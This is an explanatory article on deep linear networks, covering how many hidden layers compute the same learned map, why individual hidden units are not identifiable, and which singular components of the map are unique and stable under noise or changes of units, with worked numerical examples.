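# Hidden units and singular components in deep linear networks: what the learned map determines and what it leaves free

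## What is a deep linear network, and what would it mean to identify a hidden unit?

A deep linear network is a neural network with two or more weight matrices and no activation function. It multiplies an input vector x by each matrix in turn, from W_1 to W_L, so its output is W_L ... W_2 W_1 x. Most neural networks apply a nonlinear function between these multiplications, which lets them compute things that no single matrix can. Because a deep linear network has no such function, multiplying its matrices together gives a single matrix, W = W_L ... W_1, that produces the same output for every input. This matrix is the learned map.

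A hidden layer is a vector computed between the input and the output, and a hidden unit is one coordinate of that vector. People who study trained networks often want to say what a particular unit does, and neuroscientists ask a similar question about single cells. Deep linear networks are the simplest case in which this question is hard to answer, because very different hidden layers can produce the same map from input to output.

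### Each unit adds one simple matrix

Take a network with two weight matrices. A hidden unit has a read vector r, its row of W_1, and a write vector w, its column of W_2. The unit's activity is the inner product of r with the input, and the unit adds that activity times w to the output. Summing over all H hidden units gives

W_2 W_1 = w_1 r_1^T + w_2 r_2^T + ... + w_H r_H^T.

Every term on the right is a matrix whose rows are multiples of a single vector. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, so each term has rank one (or zero, if the unit contributes nothing). A hidden layer of H units therefore produces a map of rank at most H.

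Suppose the task is to turn the input (x_1, x_2) into (2x_1 + x_2, x_1 + 2x_2). Two units are enough, and here are two ways to set them:

| | Unit 1 reads | Unit 1 writes | Unit 2 reads | Unit 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Network B | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

Someone looking inside Network A would call unit 1 a detector for the first input. Network B has no such unit, because one of its units responds to the sum of the inputs and the other to their difference. The two networks give exactly the same output for every input, so no test of their behaviour could tell them apart.

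In a deeper network, the map is still a sum over the units of any one hidden layer. The matrices below the layer turn a unit's read vector into a direction in the input, and those above turn its write vector into a direction in the output. A network with five hidden layers therefore splits the same map into units in five ways, which generally differ.

### Why anyone studies a network that computes only a matrix

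Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, call these networks trivial in what they can express but not in how they train or generalise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the average squared error over a set of examples. Squared error is convex (bowl-shaped) as a function of the single matrix W, but generally not as a function of the separate weight matrices. For example, a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output computes abx for two numbers a and b. If the right answer is x, the error is proportional to (1 − ab)^2, which is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1 but positive at their midpoint, a = b = 0. The error is therefore not convex in a and b, because a convex function cannot rise between two of its minima.

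Cohen and Razin give a general proof that the loss is not convex unless the zero map minimizes it. The gradient for each weight matrix contains the other matrices as factors, so it is zero when all the weights are zero. A convex function has its minimum wherever its gradient is zero, so if the loss were convex, the zero map would minimize it.

Training is also nonlinear, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights of the others. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives equations for gradient descent that contain up to cubic interactions between the weights. The networks in the paper went through long plateaus separated by sudden improvements, as researchers had already seen in nonlinear networks.

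Linear networks are also attractive to study because exact formulas exist for the activity of their hidden layers. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) uses such formulas to describe all the optimal weights of a two-layer network, whatever procedure found them. It shows that two networks can compute the same function with quite different hidden activity, and that networks with similar hidden activity can compute different functions. This matters in neuroscience, where researchers commonly predict brain recordings from a model's hidden activity and often take a good fit as evidence that the model and the brain process information in similar ways.

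A recent survey, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025), makes a similar case for the model, arguing that it shares several troublesome features with practical deep learning, including a surplus of parameters, but can still be analyzed mathematically. Saxe and colleagues, however, expected linear networks to perform poorly on complex real-world problems. Results about their hidden units may also not apply to other networks. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the changes of weights that leave a network's function unchanged. These include every invertible mixing of the hidden units for a linear layer, but only reordering units and flipping their signs for a layer with the tanh activation function, at least under known conditions. Linear networks therefore allow unusually many such changes, and a proof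 that their hidden units are arbitrary does not carry over to a tanh network as it stands.

### The matrix tools

An orthogonal matrix is one whose transpose is also its inverse. It rotates or reflects vectors, preserving their lengths and the angles between them. The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and multiplying the matrix by an orthogonal matrix does not change this norm.

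Two covariance matrices summarise the training data. For data with mean zero, the input covariance Σ_xx is the average of x x^T over the examples. It describes how much the inputs vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. The input-output covariance Σ_yx is the average of y x^T, where y is the target output. If the hidden layers are wide enough not to restrict the rank, a map W has the lowest possible squared error exactly when W Σ_xx = Σ_yx. Theorists often assume whitened inputs, which are transformed so that Σ_xx is the identity matrix. The inputs then vary equally in every direction, and the best map is Σ_yx. Real data are seldom whitened, so it matters which results depend on this assumption.

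The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as W = U S V^T, where U and V are orthogonal and S has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Applied to an input, the three factors act in turn: V^T rotates it, S stretches or shrinks it along each axis, and U rotates the result into place in the output space (either rotation may include a reflection). Multiplying out gives another sum of rank-one matrices,

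W = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + ...

Each term is a singular component, with a strength s, an output direction u and an input direction v. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The read and write vectors of hidden units need not satisfy this condition. When the positive strengths are all different, the components with positive strength are unique, except that u and v can change sign together.

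The map in the example above has a component of strength 3, which takes the direction (1, 1) to itself, and a component of strength 1, which takes (1, −1) to itself. Each unit of Network B carries one component. Each unit of Network A carries half of both, plus cross-terms that cancel when the two units' contributions are added. The components are the same for both networks because they depend only on the map.

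### A short history

By the late 1980s many people considered linear units uninteresting because they compute only linear functions and several layers of them are equivalent to one. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, acknowledged both objections but studied linear networks anyway. Simulations had persuaded several researchers that gradient methods rarely got stuck in bad local minima, but no theorem supported this, and the linear case seemed a sensible place to start. There was also some evidence that linear units could develop interesting internal representations. Ralph Linsker had found that layers of them, trained with a simple local learning rule on random inputs, developed orientation-selective units similar to those in the early visual system.

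Baldi and Hornik studied networks with one hidden layer, no wider than the input or the output. They proved that, under mild conditions on the data, the squared error has a single minimum, up to equivalent choices of weights, and every other point of zero gradient is a saddle point. They stated that the main features also hold with more hidden layers. Kawaguchi (2016) later proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that every local minimum is global for any depth and any widths.

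Baldi and Hornik's remarks on the hidden layer have received less attention than the theorem, but they are the starting point for the question of hidden units. They noted that the two weight matrices "are never unique", because one can always insert an invertible matrix C and its inverse between them without changing their product. Only the overall map can be unique. For a network trained to reproduce its own input, choosing C = I would make the hidden units compute the principal components of the data (the directions of greatest variance), one per unit. Baldi and Hornik expected training to produce a rather "random" C instead. They thought this explained why earlier simulations had not revealed the link to principal components and why the work seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units.

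Saxe and colleagues studied the course of training rather than its endpoint. For whitened inputs, they took the singular value decomposition of the input-output covariance (up to a scale factor) and, for suitable starting weights, solved for the growth of each component separately. Their account of the weights also includes an undetermined matrix C. They argued that small random starting weights bring C close to an orthogonal matrix, but not to any particular one.

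### Three ways to identify a unit

Something is identifiable when the stated information determines it, up to a stated list of harmless changes. For hidden units, researchers start from at least three kinds of information, which are easy to confuse.

Whether the map determines a hidden unit is a question of parameter identifiability, which Zhao and colleagues define as the extent to which a network's function determines its parameters. Formally, the parameters are identifiable up to a group of symmetries if any two settings with the same function are related by a member of that group. For tanh networks that meet the known conditions, the function determines the collection of hidden units up to their order and signs. In a two-layer linear network, every invertible change of hidden basis preserves the function, and one such change turns Network A into Network B.

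One can also ask whether the data and the training rule fix the unit. A penalty on large weights, noise during training, the starting weights or the choice of optimiser might each favour some hidden layers over others that compute the same map. Cohen and Razin similarly note that when the examples allow several maps, it is unclear in advance which kind gradient-based training will reach. Whether the unit is fixed depends on what counts as part of the training rule. If the rule includes the exact starting weights, gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of very small steps) has only one possible outcome, so the unit is trivially identified. It is more useful to ask what stays fixed when the starting weights are random.

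Finally, identifying a hidden unit can mean matching it across independently trained networks. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron identifiability" to mean that training assigns the same features to the same neurons across random seeds. In a layer whose units are interchangeable, the random starting weights determine which unit gets which feature, so unit 7 in one run has no special relation to unit 7 in the next. Making the units formally different may not change this. If a unit is built without a connection to one pixel of an image, it may still recover that pixel's brightness from correlated neighbours, and so remain able to take on any other unit's role.

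Whether the map determines a hidden unit and whether separate training runs agree on it can have different answers. A tanh network's function may determine its collection of units, while separate runs still place them in a different order. Runs may also agree on a unit because they share an asymmetric architecture or similar starting weights, even though the map allows many alternatives. Agreement between ten trained networks is therefore evidence about the training procedure, but it does not show that the map requires the unit they share.

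### Privileged bases

Whether it makes sense to interpret a single unit depends on whether the axes of its layer are special. The usual term for special axes is a "privileged basis", which comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In the paper's definition, a layer has a privileged basis when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to line up with the layer's coordinates. Its example is the activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero one coordinate at a time. The paper points out that a transformer's residual stream, the shared running vector that its layers read from and write to, has no privileged basis, because one could rotate it, and rotate all the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

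*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an even closer parallel to the linear case. Applying a random invertible matrix M to a model's word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words), and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives an identical model with completely different coordinates. The paper usually reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis, and adds that such a basis only encourages features to line up with its axes, which they often fail to do.

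By this standard the hidden units of a deep linear network are not neurons, because nothing in its architecture distinguishes one set of hidden axes from another. But architecture may not be the only source of privilege. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined evidence that the residual stream's coordinates matter in practice, contrary to the theory. They provisionally attributed this to the optimiser Adam, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. For a linear network it therefore makes sense to call a basis privileged when the architecture, the objective or the training rule treats its axes differently from a rotated set.

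## How many different hidden layers compute the same map?

For any map that a deep linear network can compute, infinitely many hidden layers compute it, and the weights can change gradually without changing any output. How much freedom the weights have depends on the rank of the map, the widths of the layers and the inputs that appear in training.

### Inserting a matrix and undoing it

As Baldi and Hornik noted, one can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between two weight matrices. If G is the inserted matrix, W_1 becomes G W_1 and W_2 becomes W_2 G^-1, and the product stays the same:

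(W_2 G^-1)(G W_1) = W_2 W_1.

Each new hidden activity is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights from one row of G, and the output layer undoes the mixing. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) calls this change of hidden basis a "matrix-sandwich symmetry". Zhao and colleagues show that the map also stays the same when the first layer adds a constant vector b_1, provided that b_1 changes to G b_1. In a deeper network, each hidden layer can have its own G.

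Suppose that every layer has n units and that W is invertible. Every weight matrix must then be invertible too. If two networks with weight matrices W_1, W_2 and W_1', W_2' both compute W, let G = W_1' W_1^-1. Then W_1' = G W_1 and W_2' = W_2 G^-1, so the networks differ only by a change of hidden basis. The same holds at each hidden layer of a deeper network. G has n^2 entries, and almost any choice of them gives an invertible matrix, so each hidden layer adds n^2 free dimensions. For example, a network with three 100-by-100 matrices has 30,000 weights. Fixing the map imposes 10,000 conditions on them and leaves 20,000 dimensions free.

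This freedom is enough to give a single unit any nonzero read vector. The unit's new read vector is W_1^T g, where g is its row of G. Because W_1 is invertible, every nonzero read vector comes from some nonzero g, and any nonzero g can be a row of an invertible matrix. Unit 1 can therefore read only the first input, or the difference between the first two, while the network still computes W exactly. One can even choose all n read vectors at once, as long as none is a weighted sum of the others. The second layer must then equal W times the inverse of the new first layer, so this choice determines every write vector.

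The map places one condition on each unit. If W_2 W_1 = W, then W_1 W^-1 W_2 is the identity matrix, so each unit's read vector r and write vector w satisfy r^T W^-1 w = 1. This is a single equation on the 2n entries of r and w, and it no longer applies if the hidden layer has n + 1 units. One unit can then have any read and write vectors, because the other n can compute the remainder, W − w r^T.

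### One map, three hidden layers

The map in the earlier example has the matrix W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Consider three ways to split it between two layers.

Factorisation A puts the whole map in the first layer, so that W_1 = W and W_2 = I, and each hidden unit simply computes one output. Factorisation B gives each unit one singular component and divides its strength equally between the layers. The strengths are 3 and 1, so unit 1 reads and writes √3 times (0.707, 0.707), while unit 2 reads and writes (0.707, −0.707). Factorisation C uses the same matrix in both layers, namely the square root of W, with entries 1.366 on the diagonal and 0.366 off it. (A is the earlier Network A with its two matrices swapped, and B is Network B with each unit's read and write vectors rescaled to equal length.)

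| Factorisation | Unit 1 reads | Unit 2 reads | Total squared weights | Error without unit 1 | Error without unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| B | (1.225, 1.225) | (0.707, −0.707) | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| C | (1.366, 0.366) | (0.366, 1.366) | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The last two columns show the average squared error, summed over both outputs, after deleting one unit and leaving the rest unchanged. Deleting a unit removes w r^T from the map. For whitened inputs, the resulting error is the squared length of w times the squared length of r, which is 1 × 5 for either unit of A and 2 × 2 for either unit of C.

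Researchers often delete units in this way, which they call ablation, to find out how much a network depends on each one. The test would make unit 1 look nine times as important as unit 2 in factorisation B, but equally important in A and C. The units also respond differently to inputs. For example, the input (1, 1) activates both units of A and C, but not unit 2 of B.

Deleting one unit can even cause a larger error than deleting every unit. Suppose unit 1 has read vector (1, 0) and write vector (−8, −19), and unit 2 has read vector (1, 0.1) and write vector (10, 20). Their contributions mostly cancel, and their sum is exactly W. Deleting unit 1 gives an error of 425 and deleting unit 2 gives 505, but deleting both gives only 10. With W fixed, the first two errors grow without limit as the read vectors become more nearly parallel.

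After the deletion only one unit remains, and for this map no single unit can bring the error below 1, the squared strength of the weaker component. How far the error exceeds 1 depends on the chosen weights as well as the map, so ablation is a poor way to find out how the task divides into parts, though it is still a sensible way to test how a particular network would respond to damage.

### Tasks that use only part of the input

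Many tasks have a map of lower rank, and hidden layers then have a further kind of freedom. Suppose a network with two hidden units must output its first input, x_1, and ignore its second, x_2. Here are three solutions:

| Network | Unit 1 reads | Unit 1 writes | Unit 2 reads | Unit 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | x_1 | 1 | nothing | 0 |
| Spectator | x_1 | 1 | x_2 | 0 |
| Cancelling | x_1 + x_2 | 1 | x_2 | −1 |

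A change of hidden basis turns the spectator network into the cancelling network. No such change turns the idle network into either of them, because an invertible change of basis preserves the rank of W_1, which is 1 in the idle network and 2 in the other two. Ablation again gives conflicting results. Deleting unit 2 causes no error in the spectator network, but in the cancelling network it causes an error of 1 on whitened inputs, although the unit responds only to an input that has no effect on the target output.

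For this reason, Braun and colleagues point out, invertible changes of basis reach every solution only when the input and output have the same dimension and the task has full rank. Their Theorem 3.1 describes the solutions of other tasks too, for two-layer networks whose hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output. It starts from the least-squares map Σ_yx Σ_xx^+, where the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is not zero and gives zero elsewhere. The theorem divides the input space into three parts:

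- Relevant directions are those that the least-squares map uses.
- Irrelevant directions occur in the training inputs, but the least-squares map ignores them.
- Unobserved directions do not occur in the training inputs at all.

Write the least-squares map as U S V^T, keeping only the components with positive strength. Every solution then has the form

W_1 = Q √S V^T + Γ_1 P_i + Γ_2 P_u,

W_2 = U √S Q^+ + Ψ + Γ_3 P_0.

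The first term in each line performs the task. Q, which can be any matrix with linearly independent columns, places the relevant signals in the hidden layer. The directions it uses are the "core" of the hidden layer. P_i and P_u select the irrelevant and unobserved parts of the input, and Γ_1 and Γ_2 send these parts into the hidden layer. P_0 selects hidden directions that no training input activates, so Γ_3 can act on them in any way without affecting the training error. Ψ subtracts any irrelevant signal that has entered the core. In the idle network, all these extra terms are zero. The spectator network uses Γ_1 to carry x_2 outside the core. The cancelling network also lets x_2 into the core and uses Ψ to remove it.

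Ψ can remove an irrelevant signal only if a copy of it is available outside the core. Braun and colleagues state this as a rank condition, requiring irrelevant inputs to occupy at least as many dimensions outside the core as inside it. The condition is necessary but not quite sufficient. If one irrelevant input enters only the core and another enters only the space outside, the two ranks are equal, but there is no copy outside the core of the signal that Ψ would have to subtract.

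Unobserved input directions let the map itself vary. If a third input is always zero during training, its weight has no effect on the training error, but it affects the output as soon as that input is nonzero. General linear solutions, as Braun and colleagues define them, are all weights with the lowest training error, regardless of the map's values on unobserved inputs. Least-squares solutions are the ones whose map has the smallest Frobenius norm, and they all compute the same map, Σ_yx Σ_xx^+. Both kinds of solution allow the same hidden activity on the training inputs, so requiring the smallest norm does not make the hidden layer any less arbitrary there.

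### Comparing the hidden activity of different networks

A task in which a network learns facts about 16 items shows how arbitrary the hidden activity can be. Each item, such as a pea, has a random input vector and a 31-entry target vector that marks its place in a tree of categories (alive, a plant, a vegetable and so on). Braun and colleagues found a solution in which the hidden activity for the 16 items forms a picture of an elephant. This is possible because the 16 input vectors are linearly independent, so W_1 can produce any 16 hidden patterns from them. If those patterns are also linearly independent, some W_2 maps them to the right targets.

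Neuroscientists often compare networks without matching their units one by one. They commonly use the representational similarity matrix, the table of inner products between the hidden activity patterns of all pairs of inputs. Rotating or reflecting the hidden axes does not affect this table, but other changes of hidden basis do. The cosine of the angle between two hidden patterns is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the worked example, it is 0.8 in factorisation A, 0.5 in B and C, and 0 in the original Network A, where W_1 = I. B and C agree because a reflection of the hidden space turns one into the other. In the elephant network, the similarity matrix is highly structured, but it does not reflect the tree of categories.

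Braun and colleagues also simulated random walks through the set of solutions, using a task with 6 inputs, 16 hidden units, 2 outputs and 4 training examples. For least-squares solutions, they repeatedly changed both weight matrices at random, then used gradient descent and a further correction to return them to a solution. At the start of the walk, they fitted a linear decoder to compute the targets from the hidden activity. The decoder soon failed because it stayed fixed while the first layer changed. The network's own output stayed the same because its second layer changed along with the first.

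Recordings from several species show a similar drift in neural activity while perception and behaviour remain stable. Braun and colleagues conclude that such drift need not mean that the function has changed. Their simulation shows that activity can drift while the function stays the same, but not that this explains the drift in brains. They also imposed the random movement themselves, so the simulation does not show whether the randomness of ordinary training produces drift.

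Another comparison used a regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. Pairs with the same function scored only slightly higher on average than pairs with different functions. The type of solution mattered more. When the functions differed, least-squares solutions best predicted other networks' activity, and solutions with the smallest possible weights predicted it worst. Least-squares solutions can represent irrelevant inputs as well as relevant ones, so their hidden activity has more dimensions to predict from.

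The small number of examples probably exaggerates this result. If a network has four linearly independent hidden patterns for the four training inputs, a linear regression can predict any other network's four patterns from them, whatever the two networks compute. Braun and colleagues say exact outcomes depend on the task and settings, and leave a systematic study to future work. Still, the simulation shows how two networks can get a high score without computing the same function.

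Similarity matrices were no more reliable for least-squares solutions. Braun and colleagues report that the correlation between the matrices of two such walks for different functions was statistically significant at some points and not at others. The correlation also fluctuated when the functions were the same. Solutions that minimise the size of the weights, or of the hidden activity and output weights together, gave stable scores when compared with others of the same type. But the two types have different similarity matrices, so they matched imperfectly even when they computed the same function.

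### The set of all solutions in a deep network

In a network with L layers, the fibre of W is the set of all lists of matrices W_1, ..., W_L whose product is W. The smallest example is the earlier network that computes abx. The fibre of the map x is the set where ab = 1, a smooth curve with two branches. The fibre of the zero map is the set where ab = 0, which consists of two straight lines that cross at a = b = 0.

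*Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) began the study of these sets by working out how small changes in the weights change the product. Each layer contributes its own change, multiplied by all the matrices above and below it. In the small example, changing a and b by da and db changes the product by b da + a db, plus the much smaller term da db. Where the lines cross, a and b are zero, so b da + a db is zero for any da and db. In larger networks, some of the layers' contributions can vanish when the other matrices have low rank.

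A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space near every point. In *The Geometry of the Set of Equivalent Linear Neural Networks*, Shewchuk and Bhattacharya (2024) showed how to divide any fibre into a finite number of manifolds of different dimensions, according to the ranks of its matrices. In *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification*, they state that the whole fibre is sometimes a manifold but usually not.

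The exceptions include maps of the highest rank the network allows. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, proved that the fibre is smooth when the rank of W equals the width of the narrowest layer. A smooth fibre can still have separate pieces. In the worked example, the determinant of W_1 is positive in A and C and negative in B. W_1 must stay invertible, so its determinant cannot pass through zero, and no continuous path of solutions leads from A to B. Swapping the two hidden units in B puts it on the same piece as A and C, and adding a third hidden unit joins the pieces.

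For lower ranks the fibre can be much less uniform. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi give the example of two 2-by-2 matrices whose product is zero. The eight weights can satisfy this condition in three ways, which give intersecting families of networks. W_1 can be zero while W_2 is anything, or W_2 can be zero while W_1 is anything, and each case leaves four dimensions free. Or both matrices can have rank at most 1, with W_2 mapping every output of W_1 to zero, which leaves five dimensions free.

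Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi classify such solutions by the ranks of the individual matrices and of all partial products, such as W_2 W_1 and W_3 W_2. Two networks with the same layer widths can be turned into each other by changing the bases at the input, output and hidden layers exactly when all these ranks agree. Changing only the hidden bases also preserves every rank, so it cannot turn one solution into another with different ranks. The ranks count how many dimensions of signal can pass from one layer to another, but they do not determine which units carry them.

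### What the learning coefficient measures

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes Bayesian learning in models whose best parameters can form sets like these. Its main quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain it by taking a solution and measuring the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. A smaller λ therefore means more nearby weights fit almost perfectly. With enough data, a Bayesian learner concentrates on regions where λ is small.

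For a smooth fibre, the learning coefficient λ is half the codimension, which is the number of weights minus the dimension of the fibre. Moving along the fibre does not change the loss. In each of the other directions, the loss grows as the square of the distance, so a loss below ε allows a movement of about √ε, and each such direction adds 1/2 to λ. In a network of constant width n, the fibre of an invertible n-by-n map has codimension n^2, so λ = n^2/2 for any number of layers, including one.

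Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi combined their codimension formula with an earlier calculation by Miki Aoyagi and found that, for every map the network can compute, the smallest λ on the fibre is half the codimension. In other models, half the codimension is only an upper limit, so they call deep linear networks "mildly singular". Their formula also shows that a low-rank map can have a higher-dimensional fibre than an invertible one. In a network of constant width d with more than d weight matrices, the fibre of the zero map has codimension d(d + 1)/2. For width 10 this gives λ = 27.5, compared with 50 for an invertible map.

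Solutions on the same fibre can also have different learning coefficients. In the example of two 2-by-2 matrices whose product is zero, the learning coefficient λ is 2 if W_1 is zero and W_2 is invertible, but 1.5 if both have rank 1. Factorisations A, B and C all have λ = 2 because they differ by a change of hidden basis, which never alters λ.

Because λ can be calculated exactly for deep linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland used such networks, with up to about 100 million weights, to test five algorithms that estimate λ by sampling nearby weights. Researchers use similar estimates to study language models, for which exact values aren't available. The algorithms behaved differently at different solutions. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps, consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at more typical ones.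 Hitchcock and Hoogland also warn that other models can have kinds of degeneracy that deep linear networks lack.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses local geometry to compare other models that make identical predictions. It counts the independent ways a chosen family of small changes to a model can affect its predictions. For addition modulo p, two implementations with the same predictions can differ in this count by a factor of p^2. The result depends on which changes the family includes, and justifying that choice requires evidence from the architecture, the compiler that built the model, or interventions on the model.

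## Which components of the learned map are unique?

The learned map can be written as a sum of rank-one terms in many ways. Only the singular components have both input directions that are perpendicular to one another and output directions that are perpendicular to one another.

A map of rank one is a single term, so that term is unique. For a map of rank r ≥ 2, a change of hidden basis turns one set of r terms into another with the same sum. The r-by-r matrix that makes this change has r^2 entries, but r of these degrees of freedom only rescale a read vector and its write vector inversely, which leaves their term unchanged. The terms themselves therefore have r^2 − r degrees of freedom. Making the read vectors perpendicular imposes one condition on each pair of terms, or r(r − 1)/2 in all. Making the write vectors perpendicular imposes the same number, for a total of r^2 − r conditions,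 exactly enough to fix the remaining degrees of freedom.

The map W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] illustrates both requirements. If the read vectors are perpendicular and of length one, say (cos t, sin t) and (−sin t, cos t), the write vectors must be W times each of them, and the write vectors' inner product is 4 cos 2t. At t = 0 this gives Network A, whose read vectors are perpendicular but whose write vectors are not. The inner product is zero only at t = 45°, where the terms are the singular components, and at further quarter turns, which only swap those terms or flip signs.

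### Distinct and equal strengths

UCLA's *The singular value decomposition* outlines why distinct positive strengths make the components unique, up to a shared sign for u and v. The proof starts from the product

W^T W = s_1^2 v_1 v_1^T + s_2^2 v_2 v_2^T + ...

W^T W does not depend on the output directions u. Each v is an eigenvector of W^T W, which means the matrix only rescales it, by a factor of s^2. When these factors differ, the eigenvectors for each one lie on a single line, so v is fixed up to its sign. Since u = Wv/s, the sign of v determines the sign of u.

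When k components have the same strength, rotating their input directions among themselves and their output directions to match leaves the map unchanged. The map therefore determines only the subspaces that these directions span and the sum of the k terms. In the extreme case W = 2I, the map doubles every input, so any full set of perpendicular axes can serve as the input directions.

Equal strengths are common in symmetrical data. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) simulated a network learning four items with seven features: one shared by all the items, one for each of two pairs (items 1 and 2, and items 3 and 4), and one for each single item. With whitened inputs, the strengths of the learned map are proportional to √7, √3, 1 and 1. The strongest component carries what the items have in common, and the next separates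 the two pairs. The other two distinguish items within the pairs, but the map does not determine them uniquely because their strengths are equal. One can contrast item 1 with item 2 and the other item 3 with item 4. Equally, one can contrast items 1 and 3 with items 2 and 4, and the other items 1 and 4 with items 2 and 3, although no feature in the data defines these groupings.

### Why nearly equal strengths cause trouble

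Measured strengths are seldom exactly equal, but when two are close, a small change in the matrix can turn their directions a long way. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) compares the matrices [[1.01, 0], [0, 0.99]] and [[1, 0.01], [0.01, 1]]. They differ by 0.01 in every entry, and both have strengths 1.01 and 0.99, but the leading direction turns 45 degrees, from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71).

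Per-Åke Wedin proved a general bound in 1972. Suppose that an error matrix E changes the map from W to W + E, and let ‖E‖ be the largest factor by which E stretches any vector. Let δ be the gap between the strengths s_k and s_{k+1} of W. If ‖E‖ is smaller than δ, then

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (δ − ‖E‖),

where θ is the largest angle between the subspaces that the top k input directions span before and after the change. The same bound holds for the output directions. The strengths need no such condition, because none of them can move by more than ‖E‖.

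The map [[2, 1], [1, 2]] has a gap of 2, so an error of size 0.1 can turn its leading direction by at most about 3 degrees. In the earlier two-by-two example, the gap is 0.02 and the error is about 0.014, which makes the right-hand side of the bound greater than 1. Since a sine is never greater than 1, the bound then rules out no angle.

The direction of a component in the middle of the list can be trusted only if its strength is well separated from the strengths of both neighbors. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) states bounds for individual singular vectors under this condition. If components 3 and 4 have nearly the same strength but differ clearly from 2 and 5, one can trust the plane they span but not the individual direction of either component.

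Wedin's bound allows for the worst possible error of a given size, and random errors usually do less damage. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) proves bounds for random noise that remain useful in cases where Wedin's is loose or empty. Even so, noise can hide a real pattern completely. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of K_o items that tend to share K_f features, hidden among N_o items and N_f features. A feature occurs with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. They defined the category's coherence as

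C = (p − q)^2 K_f K_o / (q(1 − q) √(N_f N_o)).

When the numbers of items and features are very large, the leading singular vectors overlap with the category only if its coherence C is greater than 1. With 1,000 items, 1,000 features, p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, a category of 20 items and 20 features has a coherence of 0.71, so the decomposition misses it. A category of 30 items and 30 features has a coherence of 1.6, and the leading direction lies about 52 degrees from the category's true direction. The components of the noisy data are unique in both cases, so uniqueness is not evidence that a component reflects a real category.

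### The best approximation of a given rank

The singular components also give the rank-k matrix closest to W, even though the definition of that matrix does not involve orthogonality. Carl Eckart and Gale Young showed in 1936 that keeping the k strongest components and dropping the rest minimises the squared difference, summed over all entries. The remaining error is the sum of the squared strengths of the dropped components. In the worked example, the best rank-one approximation has 1.5 in every entry and leaves an error of 1, so no single hidden unit could do better in the earlier ablations.

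*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) describes how any choice of k components gives a point where the error has zero gradient among matrices of rank k. If s_k is strictly greater than s_{k+1}, only the k strongest components give a minimum. When all the strengths differ, one can therefore recover the components by finding the best approximations of rank 1, 2, 3 and so on and subtracting each from the next. The differences are orthogonal even though the procedure does not impose orthogonality.

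This argument depends on the norm used to measure the error. *The Extraordinary SVD* states the theorem for the operator norm, the largest factor by which the difference stretches a vector. The smallest possible error is then s_{k+1}, but several matrices can achieve it. In the worked example, keeping the top component at any strength from 2 to 4 gives an operator-norm error of 1.

### Changing the units changes the components

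In *On the Early History of the Singular Value Decomposition* (1993), Stewart describes matrix decomposition, or "canonical form", as one of the most fruitful ideas in matrix theory. A form is canonical relative to a set of permitted changes. If we allow rotations and reflections of the input and output spaces, we can make any matrix diagonal with its singular values in descending order, and this form keeps only those values. If we allow any invertible matrix to be applied to each space, we can reduce every matrix of rank r to a diagonal matrix with r ones and zeros elsewhere, which keeps only the rank.

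Rotations preserve length, but a change of units does not. Suppose that the first input of W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] is a length in millimetres, and someone records it in centimetres instead. The recorded number becomes ten times smaller, so its weights must become ten times larger to give the same outputs. The matrix is now [[20, 1], [10, 2]], with strengths of about 22.4 and 1.34 in place of 3 and 1. Converted back to millimetres, the top component reads along (0.78, 0.63), where before it read along (0.71, 0.71). The weaker component used to read the difference between the inputs, and now reads almost nothing but the second input. In millimetres, the original terms are

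W = [[1.5, 1.5], [1.5, 1.5]] + [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]],

and the terms found in centimetres are

W = [[2.00, 1.60], [1.01, 0.81]] + [[0.00, −0.60], [−0.01, 1.19]].

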